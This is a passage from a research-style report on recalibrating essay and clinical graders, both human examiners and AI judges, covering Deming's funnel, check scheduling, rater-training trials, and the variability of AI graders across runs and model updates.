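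Lee and colleagues prove that the corrected share is less biased than the raw one once the calibration set exceeds roughly 2q/(2q − 1)² items, provided that q₀ and q₁ both equal q and the set has equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This is about 3 items when q is 0.9 and 110 when it is 0.55. The proof is for large sets, so the 3 shouldn't be taken literally. Bias is also an average over many possible calibration sets, so a programme, which has just one, can still have a large error. In one of their examples, with a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.7, they needed about 200 calibration items to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

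### Over-adjustment

If a grader hasn't changed, d is zero and every correction based on a sample adds error. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this with a funnel. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops a marble through the funnel onto a paper target, and may move the funnel after each drop to try to get closer. Deming called such adjustments "tampering" when people made them without first studying why the results varied.

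Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* lists Deming's four rules for moving a funnel that drops marbles at a target. The best rule for a stable process is to leave the funnel aimed at the target. Another rule is to move the funnel after each drop by the size of the last error, in the opposite direction. The random errors e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on each have variance s². The first marble lands e₁ away from the target, so the operator moves the funnel to −e₁. The second marble then lands at e₂ − e₁. The operator moves the funnel by the opposite of that, to −e₂, and the third marble lands at e₃ − e₂. Every result after the first contains two independent errors, so correcting a stable process by its last error doubles the variance to 2s² and increases the typical error by 41 percent.

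The same thing happens if a supervisor rereads one essay, finds the score a point too high, and has the examiner mark everything a point lower until the next check. Basing each correction on the average of n items reduces the damage, because the variance is then s²(1 + 1/n). This is 10 percent higher than with no correction when n is 10, and 2.5 percent higher when n is 40.

In *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* (Shraim, 2018), three students repeatedly fired a catapult. When they left its settings alone, the limits within which nearly all launches should land were 11.1 inches apart. When they could adjust the settings to hit a target, the limits were 28.1 inches apart, or 2.5 times as wide. Shraim calculated the limits from differences between consecutive launches, and by that method Deming's rule would make them only 1.7 times as wide. The students could change several settings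 at once, so clumsy adjustments probably account for much of the remaining increase. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from one team in a classroom demonstration.

The funnel experiment is a poor model for a process that drifts. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepted that adjusting a process can increase variance, but argued that this is uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control had worked very well for decades. Whether to recalibrate graders therefore depends on whether most of the variation between checks is drift or chance.

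Engineers have a compromise for processes with some of both. Del Castillo and Göb (2019), in *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy*, trace it to work by Box and Jenkins in 1963. The operator keeps a running forecast of how far the process is from its target, weighted toward recent results, and adjusts the process only when the forecast leaves a band around the target. Box and Jenkins showed that this minimises total cost when each adjustment has a fixed cost and the cost of being off target rises with the square of the distance. Retraining examiners fits that description fairly well, since a session costs about the same however far off they are.

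Jensen and Vardeman later showed that a band of this kind is still optimal when adjustments are free but imprecise. This seems relevant to human graders, because an examiner asked to be slightly more lenient may become much more lenient. ETS's monthly accuracy check is similar, though it prompts an investigation rather than an adjustment.

### How often to check

Checking more often gives drift less time to build up. But if the number of anchor items per week is fixed, it also makes each check less precise. The following calculation is an illustration with invented values.

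Suppose a grader's severity drifts by r points a week in one direction, and every T weeks a programme uses n anchor items to reset it. Right after a reset, the average squared error in severity is s²/n. After t weeks, drift has added r²t², and the average of r²t² from 0 to T is r²T²/3. The estimation error is as likely to be positive as negative, so the two parts simply add up:

Average squared error = s²/n + r²T²/3

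With an s of 0.6, an r of 0.05 and ten anchor items for every week of grading, the results are:

| Schedule | Part from estimation | Part from drift | Typical error (square root of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items every week | 0.036 | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 30 items every 3 weeks | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.14 |
| 40 items every 4 weeks | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.15 |
| 80 items every 8 weeks | 0.005 | 0.053 | 0.24 |

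The weekly schedule does worse than the four-weekly one because it keeps resetting the grader using ten noisy items. It does better only if the drift is faster than about 0.073 points a week. If *a* is the number of items per week, the best interval is the cube root of 3s²/(2ar²), which is 2.8 weeks here. Doubling the drift rate would shorten the best interval by a little over a third. The rows for three and four weeks show that small departures from the best interval make little difference.

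These results depend on three assumptions. The first is that each reset uses only the latest check. If the programme averaged the last four weekly checks, it would have 40 items every week. Its estimate would lag behind the drift by a week and a half, but the typical error would fall to 0.14. Pooling checks gives a smaller typical error than the four-weekly schedule at any speed of drift. It is easy when the programme adjusts scores, because the grader's unadjusted scores remain comparable. After retraining, however, the old checks reflect how the grader used to score.

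The calculation also assumes that drift is linear. Examiners may forget their training quickly at first and more slowly later, while a hosted AI grader may stay the same for months and then change overnight. After a sudden change, the scores stay wrong until the next check, which is a reason to check often even if each check is small.

The assumption that matters most is that retraining removes all of the error the check found. If each session removes only half, the typical error under the four-weekly schedule doubles to 0.31 points, because the grader starts every period with drift left over from earlier ones. Under the weekly schedule it falls to 0.13 points, because half-corrections are less sensitive to noise and the next one comes soon. The weekly schedule then becomes the more accurate one. A programme can't choose a sensible interval without knowing how fast its graders drift and how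 much of the error its retraining removes.

### When the reference moves too

So far the reference standard has been fixed. Suppose instead that a programme retrains its human graders to match an AI grader, and developers refit the AI grader to those graders' scores. In this invented example, the human graders start out accurate and the AI grader is 0.6 points too lenient. In each round, the human graders move halfway towards the AI grader. The developers then refit the AI grader to the new human scores, but it ends up 0.1 points more lenient than the human graders, perhaps because it gives too much credit for length.

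| | People's error | Machine's error | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After round 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| After round 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| After round 7 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

After seven rounds of recalibration, the human graders are as lenient as the machine was at the start, and the machine is even more lenient. Recalibration still passes the usual check, because the gap between human and machine scores fell from 0.6 points to 0.1 and stayed there.

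The standard can drift even without a consistent bias. In Deming's funnel experiment, the fourth rule is to set the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed. Errors accumulate because nothing returns the aim to the target. A programme follows the same rule if it uses each round's scores as the reference for the next. With 40 items per round and an s of 0.6, each round adds a random error of about 0.09 points. After 16 rounds, the standard is typically 0.38 points from the original, four times the error from a single round, even though each round stays close to the one before.

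Matching the current reference and matching the original standard are therefore separate goals. The score adjustment that the Center for Assessment describes serves only the first. When Zhang and Yang selected research proposals after a model update, the method that best reproduced the new version's choices was worse than a simpler one at finding the proposals that human reviewers had rated as sound.

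Collecting more judgments from the same graders doesn't solve this. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied AI graders that compare two answers and tend to prefer elaborate ones. If we raise the assumed quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and reduce the assumed bias toward elaboration by the same amount, the predicted result of every comparison stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the comparisons how much of the graders' preference reflects quality and how much is bias. Using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

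A developer can still produce "debiased" scores by assuming that elaborate answers are no better on average than plain ones. If that assumption is false, the correction removes real differences in quality from the scores. It can also do harm when the grader is unbiased. In a simulation of such a grader by Xu and colleagues, the correction lowered the share of the best answers identified from 0.86 to 0.79.

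Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to present the same content in a plain and an elaborate form, so that any preference between them must be bias. The other is to try the correction on a few anchor items with trusted scores and use it only if it improves agreement with those scores. With at least ten anchor items, this test wrongly approved no corrections in 6,000 decisions, though the researchers say their sample can only rule out an error rate above 6 percent. For the people and the machine in the example, the trusted scores would have to come from before the first round, or from experts who hadn't been trained to match the machine.

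## Experiments on recalibrating human graders

Experiments could recalibrate some graders more often than others and compare their accuracy to measure how fast graders drift and how much retraining reduces their error. Researchers have rarely done this. Most have tested the training that graders get before they start, and those results may not apply to graders who once knew the standard but have drifted from it.

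### How long one calibration lasts

In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) studied what happened when graders calibrated less often. The GRE is an American test for admission to graduate school that includes essays. Forty-six experienced graders scored up to 630 essays each, all from one of two types of prompt. The influence of the first day's calibration lasted through at least three days of scoring. Wendler and colleagues concluded that daily calibration may be unnecessary for these prompts, and that reducing it is unlikely to make scores less accurate.

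The result may not hold for new graders, because people who already know a rubric well are less likely to forget it. Accuracy may also have depended on the type of prompt. The essays may not have had the mix of scores that graders see in ordinary work, and some scores are easier to get right than others. If the experiment had more clear cases than usual, a small shift in a grader's standard would have changed fewer scores.

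An experiment with 46 graders that finds no difference can rule out a large loss of accuracy but not a small one. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the graders calibrated daily and half only once, and that graders' true rates of exact agreement vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference between the two groups' averages would then have a 95 percent margin of error of about 3 points, however many essays each person scored, and about 4 points for one type of prompt alone.

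Calibrating less often also saves little effort. A grader who scores 200 essays a day and calibrates on 10 more spends about 5 percent of the day's effort on calibration, so calibrating every third day would save about 3 percent. That is worthwhile if accuracy stays the same, but probably not if it falls by a couple of points.

Three days is still much longer than the fifteen-minute break after which NAEP teams calibrate. Both programmes may be right, since NAEP scorers keep changing questions, while GRE graders use the same rubric for long periods. NAEP trainers also use calibration sets to address specific scoring problems they have found by rereading scorers' work. The GRE result concerns routine calibration, so it gives no reason to stop this targeted use.

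In *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, Davis followed 20 experienced English teachers for about three weeks as they scored recorded answers from the speaking part of TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. They scored 100 answers before any training and 100 in each of three later sessions. In the first session they had no rubric, only sample answers with scores. The training then gave them the rubric, explanations of the sample scores, and practice in which they saw the reference score after giving each of their own.

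Before training, the teachers' severity and consistency were already typical of working graders on such tests. Training improved their agreement with each other and with the reference scores. Further experience changed little, although agreement with the reference scores kept rising somewhat. The training showed no sign of wearing off, but each later session began with the rubric and a set of sample answers, which lightly recalibrated the teachers. Davis also had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

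Graders seem to have relied on sample answers for much of the guidance one would expect from the rubric. The more accurate graders went back to the samples more often and took longer to decide on a score. This doesn't prove that looking at samples improves accuracy, because careful graders may simply be more accurate and also check the samples more. Encouraging graders to check them takes little effort, though, and Davis recommends keeping the samples available during scoring.

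### Screening graders with a short test

Many programmes use a calibration set both to refresh graders' memories and to decide who may score. These two uses need different evidence, because a test can identify accurate graders without making anyone more accurate.

*An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring* (Ricker-Pedley, 2011) studied the first use. Forty-five graders scored a 75-response calibration set and then 100 more responses, all from a retired GRE prompt with vetted scores. Graders who did well on the calibration set tended to do well afterwards. The full set was more reliable than a 10-response test and predicted later accuracy better, but the two classified graders the same way in 87 percent of cases.

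That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it means that about 6 of the 45 graders received a different verdict. Like any raw percentage of agreement, it also isn't corrected for chance.

The effect on an individual grader is easy to calculate. Assume that passing requires exact agreement on 70 percent of responses, the level NAEP sets for its longer scales, and that each response is an independent trial:

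| Grader's true rate of exact agreement | Passes a 10-response test | Passes at least one of two such tests | Passes a 75-response test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 62% | 4% |
| 70% | 65% | 88% | 50% |
| 80% | 88% | 99% | 98% |

The short test rejects few good graders, especially if they can retake it. But a grader clearly below the standard has a better than even chance of passing within two attempts. A programme that relies on a ten-response test therefore needs another check once scoring starts.

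Ricker-Pedley also tried a stricter rule, under which a grader must not give any discrepant scores, meaning scores far from the reference. Results under this rule correlated better with later exact agreement, but the rule classified graders much less accurately when the test was short. Chance explains at least part of that inaccuracy. A grader who badly misjudges 3 percent of responses has a 74 percent chance of getting through 10 responses without such an error, but only a 10 percent chance of getting through 75. That grader will often pass the short test and fail the long one, even if their grading has not changed.

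### Known checks and ordinary work

Calibration scores are useful to a programme only if they relate to the scores that candidates receive. In *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, Choi and Wolfe (2020) could compare the two more closely than most researchers because they tracked new graders through real scoring. An extra training session with a mentor raised accuracy on the calibration essays by about six percent, but had a smaller effect on the monitoring essays, which programmes use to check graders while they work.

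Choi and Wolfe found that calibration was screening out graders, not that graders had learned to pass the test. Graders who fail a calibration set don't go on to score, so monitoring essays mostly go to those who have just passed. To see how this can hide the benefit of training, suppose graders' exact agreement is 85 percent on good days and 65 percent on bad days, and the calibration set keeps them from scoring on every bad day.

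| | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days that are good | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy on calibration essays, all days | 75% | 81% |
| Accuracy on monitoring essays, good days only | 85% | 85% |

The training raises calibration accuracy by six points but does not change monitoring accuracy. It is still useful because the programme now turns graders away on 20 percent of days instead of 50, but candidates' scores are no more accurate than before. Real calibration sets pass some graders who are having a bad day, so in practice part of the improvement would also appear in monitoring accuracy.

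Calibration scores can therefore overstate how much retraining improves the final scores, even when the retraining works and nobody is trying to impress. How much they overstate it depends on how strict the gate is. This particular explanation doesn't apply where a programme uses calibration only as a refresher and lets everyone score afterwards.

Choi and Wolfe also found that new graders became more accurate with experience on average, but that the change varied between individuals. Davis saw little change after training, perhaps because his graders were already experienced teachers and did only three more sessions. If graders differ this much, checking them all at the same frequency wastes effort on some and misses problems in others.

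Known checks can also mislead because people work more carefully when they think someone is checking. Psychologists studied this in the 1970s, when many of them relied on trained observers to record behaviour in homes and classrooms. Reid (1970), in *Reliability Assessment of Observation Data*, trained seven observers to code videotaped behaviour. They first worked knowing that he was checking their agreement with existing codes. He then told them that nobody else would be coding the tapes, but kept checking secretly. Their agreement fell by about 25 percentage points.

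Seven observers is a very small sample, and the drop may partly reflect time since training, because the secret checks came later. Even so, the drop is several times larger than the training effect that Choi and Wolfe measured. If something similar happens in essay scoring, a grader could pass every announced calibration set and still be much less accurate the rest of the day. It would also make the GRE experiment harder to interpret, because knowing that researchers would examine their scores may have kept graders accurate on the days without calibration.

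Other experiments from that period produced shared drift, like that of graders C and D in the earlier example. Kent, O'Leary and colleagues (1974) found that observers who worked together agreed better with each other than with observers from other groups, although everyone had learned the same code. DeMaster, Reid and Twentyman (1977) compared pairs of observers who received different amounts of feedback, and found that partners agreed with each other more closely than with the fixed standard. Comparing notes with a colleague evidently creates a shared standard, which may differ from the one in the manual.

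These experiments distinguish extra care on known test items from drift shared by the whole group, and the two problems call for different checks. Hiding which items are tests addresses the first problem, but it addresses shared drift only if the hidden items have reference scores from outside the group. Secretly having a second member of the same team score the work would therefore remove only the first problem.

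Graders can also drift after passing a calibration test. *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, required its observers to reach an intraclass correlation of at least 0.9 with earlier coding before they began, and all of them did. When other observers later recoded ten randomly chosen videos, they found that the person coding brushing movements had drifted. This is a single case, and the researchers weren't testing recalibration, but it shows that recoding a small sample of ordinary work can catch drift that even a thorough test at the start can't.

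### Trials with medical examiners

Medicine has more controlled experiments on recalibrating graders than essay scoring does, because medical schools depend on senior doctors' ratings of students and trainees. The usual method is frame-of-reference training, in which examiners score recorded performances, compare their scores with an agreed benchmark and discuss the differences. Essay graders do something similar with a calibration set.

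Cook, Dupras and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of Rater Training on Reliability and Accuracy of Mini-CEX Scores*, ran a randomised trial of a training workshop for supervisors who use the mini-CEX, a short form for rating a trainee doctor after watching a consultation. Some supervisors attended the workshop immediately, and those who attended later served as the comparison group. The trial's registration, Mayo Clinic's *Effect of Faculty Development on Mini-CEX Score Reliability and Accuracy*, lists agreement between raters on videotaped consultations as the main outcome and defines accuracy as agreement with the level of performance that the actors' script called for. The workshop improved neither agreement between raters nor accuracy.

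Once everyone had attended, the results for real consultations looked better. The intraclass correlation was 0.34 after the workshop, compared with 0.18 before. But Cook and colleagues found that the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in a score, was similar in both periods. If errors stayed the same size, the correlation can have risen only because the real differences between consultations became larger. The arithmetic is

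(0.34 / 0.66) / (0.18 / 0.82) ≈ 2.3

so the variance between consultations would have had to be about 2.3 times as large. A more varied group of trainees or patients could produce that without any change in the raters. The raters' confidence did change, from an average of 3.8 to 4.4 on a six-point scale. They felt surer of their ratings after a workshop that, in the randomised comparison, hadn't made those ratings more accurate.

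*Effects of Training in Direct Observation of Medical Residents' Clinical Competence* (Holmboe, Hawkins and Huot, 2004) found a longer-lasting effect of a different kind. The study randomised hospital teaching programmes, and 37 doctors completed it. The training combined short lectures, scoring of videotapes and practice with actors. Eight months later, the trained doctors rated nine videotaped consultations more severely than the untrained ones did. This is good evidence that training can change a grader's severity for months, but it doesn't show that the new severity was right.

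In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomised 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training and had them assess trainees tying knots and suturing. Training had no significant effect on any of the four assessment forms. A 2018 trial by Robertson and colleagues has nearly the same title, design and task, and is probably the published version of the same experiment, so the two should not count as independent null results.

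Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies of examiners who watch students perform set clinical tasks. They found inconsistent effects. Four of the studies, by Newble, Weitz, Watari and Yeates with their colleagues, compared trained examiners with a group that got less training or none:

| Study | Graders | Training | Tested after | Result |
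|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newble, 1980 | 18 examiners | None, 30 minutes or 2.5 hours | 2 months | No significant improvement in agreement |
| Weitz, 2014 | 21 physicians | 90-minute workshop or none | 4 days | No measurable gain in accuracy, but greater severity |
| Watari, 2023 | 36 physical therapists | Two 90-minute online discussions, or an explanation of the rubric | Immediately and 1 month | More accurate than the comparison group both times |
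| Yeates, 2026 | 171 examiners at 12 medical schools | 35 minutes of benchmark videos and discussion, or none | Immediately | No overall effect on accuracy, but better scoring of a borderline performance |

The small studies could easily have missed a useful effect. A study of 21 graders in two roughly equal groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in accuracy only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. With 171 graders, the minimum is about 0.4 standard deviations. The null result from Yeates and colleagues is therefore the most informative of the three, at least for a single short session.

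Yeates and colleagues also found that training reduced the variability of outlying examiners, and Watari and colleagues found that training did not help therapists who were already accurate. These findings fit the idea that recalibration helps most where there is something to correct. But both results from the Yeates trial were secondary outcomes, and its many examiners all scored the same two target performances, one borderline and one good. The improvement might therefore be specific to that borderline student.

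In a 2016 study by Byrne and colleagues, 80 participants scored borderline and excellent performances and tended to be less accurate on the borderline ones. If this result holds up, programmes that build calibration sets from clear examples are giving graders practice on the work where they need it least.

These trials don't give a usable estimate of how quickly training wears off. Thampy and colleagues found mixed results immediately after training and no improvement at four days or two months, yet they count two studies as showing benefits at one month. One of these trained dental examiners weekly for a month and then retested them, so it doesn't measure what remains a month after training ends. Only the other, a study of 36 physical therapists, is left to support a benefit at one month. More training didn't reliably help. In the Newble study, examiners with 2.5 hours of training did no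 better than those with 30 minutes, and in another study, scores varied more after three-hour workshops.

The most common effect of training is that examiners become more severe. Thampy and colleagues list several studies in which trained examiners gave lower marks or failed more students, and the doctors in the 2004 trial also became more severe. This may be a correction if untrained examiners are too lenient, but examiners in the Weitz study became more severe without becoming measurably more accurate. Training only some examiners could therefore make results less fair, because a student's mark would depend on whether their examiner had been trained.

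Studies without a comparison group tend to look much more favourable. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* reports that raters' intraclass correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training. These raters were learning a new form, and they agreed so little at the start that almost any instruction might have helped. We should not expect a similar gain from retraining graders who have used a form for years.

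There is little evidence even on first-time training. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, searched seven databases and found only 14 prospective studies of training physicians to evaluate trainees. There is even less evidence on refresher training, which institutions commonly require of examiners who continue in the role. None of the 20 studies in the later review tested it.

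### Feedback and graders who reject the benchmark

A programme can recalibrate graders between scheduled sessions by telling them during scoring that they have become too harsh or too lenient. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-Time Feedback on Rater Drift in Constructed-Response Items*, tried this in a Californian school examination. They estimated graders' severity in five successive periods and gave the results to the graders' supervisors, called table leaders, who passed the information on. Severities moved towards the average.

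The experiment was meant to compare graders who got feedback with graders who didn't, but the comparison failed, probably because the leaders let what they had learned affect both groups. So it isn't clear that feedback caused the change. Moving towards the group's average also doesn't prove that the graders became more accurate.

Wendler, Leusner and colleagues (2019) interviewed 36 ETS graders by telephone for *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback*. The graders wanted feedback on accuracy to be immediate and concise and to explain why a score was wrong, and the less experienced among them wanted it more often. This is sensible advice, but there is reason not to treat graders' satisfaction as evidence that the feedback works, because in the medical trial confidence rose but accuracy did not.

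Explaining the benchmark matters partly because graders may not accept it. In *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, Edwards and colleagues (2025) showed 16 examiners a benchmark performance and gave them the agreed score, with reasons, either before or after they watched. They then interviewed the examiners. Some examiners adjusted their expectations when their own score differed. Others dismissed the benchmark, particularly when they found the reasons unconvincing. Those who knew the agreed score in advance engaged less with the performance.

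The study didn't measure any effect on scoring, but it suggests one reason the trials disagree. Two workshops of the same length, with the same videos, could have different results if one panel justified its scores better. The study also suggests having graders commit to a score before they see the reference. Edwards and colleagues mention another null result, in which three benchmark videos failed to make anaesthetists more accurate at assessing non-technical skills. That training was less specific to the task the anaesthetists would assess, and more time passed before the test.

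A grader who rejects the benchmark is a particular problem for periodic checks. If they think the official standard is too lenient, they can learn what the calibration set requires, give those scores when tested, and keep using their own standard for everything else. Repeating the calibration set would only give them more practice at passing it.

### Why standards move

Besides carelessness and disagreement, the work of grading can itself cause a grader's standard to drift. Davis found small but significant correlations between each score and the score for the previous candidate, which suggests that graders partly judge an answer by comparison with the one they have just heard. He tested this by playing graders two answers and asking whether they deserved the same score. If judgment is comparative, this should have been easier than scoring the answers separately, but the graders did worse.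 Many found it hard to remember the first answer while listening to the second, so the test didn't settle the question.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, found a larger effect that builds up over many judgments. People viewed a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each one was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots gradually fell from half to 6 percent. As blue dots became rare, these participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. A comparison group, for whom the share stayed the same, didn't make this shift.

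Warning people that blue dots would become less common didn't prevent the shift, and neither did paying them to be consistent. The same shift occurred when people judged whether faces looked threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. Judging proposals is the closest of these tasks to grading, because people had to read a text and apply a standard to it.

An examiner whose candidates improve during the season might drift for the same reason. As failing scripts become rare, weak passes would look worse by comparison, and the examiner would start to fail some of them. But participants in these experiments had no rubric or scored examples to return to, and both might well reduce the effect. Feedback can reverse it. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, told participants after each judgment whether they had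 been correct, and those participants became more reluctant to identify the rare category. Which way a grader drifts may therefore depend on the amount and kind of feedback.

Calibration sets usually contain a fairly even spread of scores, so they can miss an examiner whose standard has shifted. Suppose an examiner correctly fails every script that deserves it but has also started to fail one passing script in ten. About 9 percent of this examiner's fails are mistakes when half of all scripts deserve to fail, but the share rises to about 61 percent when only 6 percent of scripts deserve to fail. In a calibration set with five passing scripts, the same examiner would have a 59 percent chance of making no mistakes. The chance would be higher if those five were clear passes, or if seeing an even mix of scores again moved the examiner's standard back during the test. Seeded items avoid this last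 problem because graders mark them among the work that is shifting their standard, but they reveal this examiner's mistakes only if some of them are weak passes.

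## Experiments on recalibrating AI graders

An AI grader's scores can change because of random sampling inside the model, a reworded prompt or a new version. Even an unchanged grader can become less accurate when the work it grades changes. Researchers can separate these causes more cleanly than with human graders, partly because an AI grader doesn't remember earlier sessions unless someone supplies a record. They can give it the same work fifty times, or run the old and new versions side by side. Most of these experiments compare a grader with itself or another version, and only some check either one against human experts.

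### Repeat grading by an unchanged model

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much a grader's verdicts vary when nobody changes the grader. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of a model's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict on the same pair. A minority of pairs caused most of the variation. The median rate across pairs was 4 percent for one model and 6 percent for the other, but each model exceeded 20 percent on 8 of the 29 pairs.

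These were hard cases because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, and the models rated both above 9 out of 10 on average. Graders would probably be steadier on ordinary work. The order of the two answers varied at random between runs, so the 13.6 percent includes any preference for the first answer as well as sampling noise. But this figure understates how often two single runs would disagree. If a share f of verdicts goes against the majority, two runs differ with probability 2f(1 − f). For the 15 least stable pairs, f averaged 23.6 percent, so two runs would disagree about a third of the time.

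Most models have a temperature setting that controls how random their output is. Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0 for the main test. At temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely answer, the rates fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to rounding and batching on the provider's servers. The order of the answers may also have contributed, since the verdicts on one pair still split evenly, as they would if the model always chose whichever answer came first. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests at temperature 0, which helps explain their very high reliabilities.

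Rewording the prompt can change even a grader's usual verdict. Yagubyan tried a second prompt with the same meaning on ten of the pairs, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Each model judged each pair only 20 times per prompt, so chance probably decided some of the close cases. Still, a programme that edits a grader's prompt should check the grader again, even when the edit looks cosmetic.

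Much stronger models also vary when they grade the same work repeatedly. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had AI systems write research papers on topics that scientists had proposed. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then graded the same 52 papers four times each, using rubrics that the scientists had edited. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5 percent of the papers the same overall grade all four times, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7 percent. On individual rubric items, though, Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent, with 93 to 95 percent of its ratings unchanged, compared with 88 to 90 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

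The two results are compatible because a paper passed each part of the assessment only if it met every condition in that part, so one changed rating could change the grade. Suppose a rubric has 20 independent items, each with a 95 percent chance of getting the same rating all four times. The chance that all 20 ratings stay the same is 36 percent. A programme can make its final grades more or less stable just by changing how it combines the items.

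GPT-6 Astra's verdicts also matched all 41 of the scientists' comments about whether papers had met their goals. They matched only 64 percent of the comments about scientific quality that the rubrics covered, and making the verdicts more repeatable wouldn't close that gap.

Repeating each grading and taking the majority verdict reduces sampling noise. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the 50-run majority 86.6 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for the majority of three runs and 95 percent for 11. Repetition also helps periodic checks. When the same models scored answers separately, their scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If a programme scores 40 anchor items once in April and once in October, noise of that size can shift the average by about 0.26 points in either direction without any drift. Scoring each item four times on both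 occasions would halve that margin to 0.13.

### Three model updates tested on the same work

Zhang and Yang tested what happens when a new version of a grader replaces an old one. They used downloadable models so they could fix the exact version of each grader, and they studied the updates from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. All six models scored research proposals from a set of 348, which came from machine-learning conference submissions and had soundness scores from human reviewers. The 48 anchor items were 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 that the researchers hadn't selected for either quality.

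Zhang and Yang preregistered the experiment in six stages, fixing the prompts, code and planned tests for each stage before seeing any of its grades. They later made 17 amendments and logged them all. The full study contains 14,882 gradings.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in severity on anchor items | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
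| Change in severity on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors, old and new | 1.88, 3.17 | 1.00, 3.92 | 0.73, 0.24 |
| Rank correlation, old version with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation of each version with itself, old and new | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.34, 0.76 |

The first three rows are in standard deviations of the scores. The rank correlation is Kendall's, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

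The last row is needed to interpret the one above it. Qwen's two versions ranked the proposals somewhat differently, but each version's own ranking changed nearly as much when it scored the same proposals twice. Gemma's two versions differed from each other far more than either differed from itself, so most of the difference came from the update. The old Mistral model was so inconsistent that its ranking was a poor baseline for judging its replacement.

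Sampling noise also affects the study's most striking figures. Zhang and Yang report that the updates changed 37 percent of Qwen's selection of the top 30 percent of proposals, 39 percent of Gemma's and 59 percent of Mistral's. But the old Qwen model changed 24 percent of its own selection when it scored the pool again, and the new one changed 29 percent. Beyond this noise, the updates added about 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. That implies totals of about 52 percent for Gemma and 34 percent for Mistral, which don't match the reported 39 and 59 percent. The treatment of tied scores may explain the Mistral discrepancy, but the rank correlations are safer to rely on for both Gemma and Mistral.

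The new Mistral model gave the same score to 93 percent of the 300 proposals outside the anchor set. It still distinguished between proposals to some extent, but failed to turn its assessments into meaningful scores. Its comments were specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed slightly more for flawed anchors than for sound ones, whereas the old model had listed slightly fewer for the flawed ones.

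Changing the temperature didn't fix this, but rewording the rubric partly did. The new wording reduced the share of anchor proposals with the most common score from 90 to 65 percent, though the scores still varied much less than the old model's. A check of average severity alone would have shown only that the grader was more lenient, and someone might then have subtracted a constant from scores that carried almost no information.

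Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. These shifts were more important than the change in Gemma's average, where they mostly cancelled out. They seem to have been improvements, since Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. A programme that kept Gemma 3 to preserve its rankings would have kept the less accurate grader.

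### Does a newer grader become stricter?

Newer models don't always grade more harshly, though developers sometimes assume they do. The Qwen and Mistral results contradict that assumption, and two commercial updates went in opposite directions on the same anchor items. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 more lenient than its smaller one. Five pairs of models are too few to establish which direction is more common, but they show that a programme has to measure the shift because its direction varies.

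Newer graders aren't reliably more accurate either. Zhang and Yang describe an earlier audit that compared Qwen 3 models of increasing size and successive releases from another developer, MiniMax, on four collections of paired answers. Only the increase from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a robust gain in accuracy. Further increases in Qwen 3 model size and the MiniMax updates did not.

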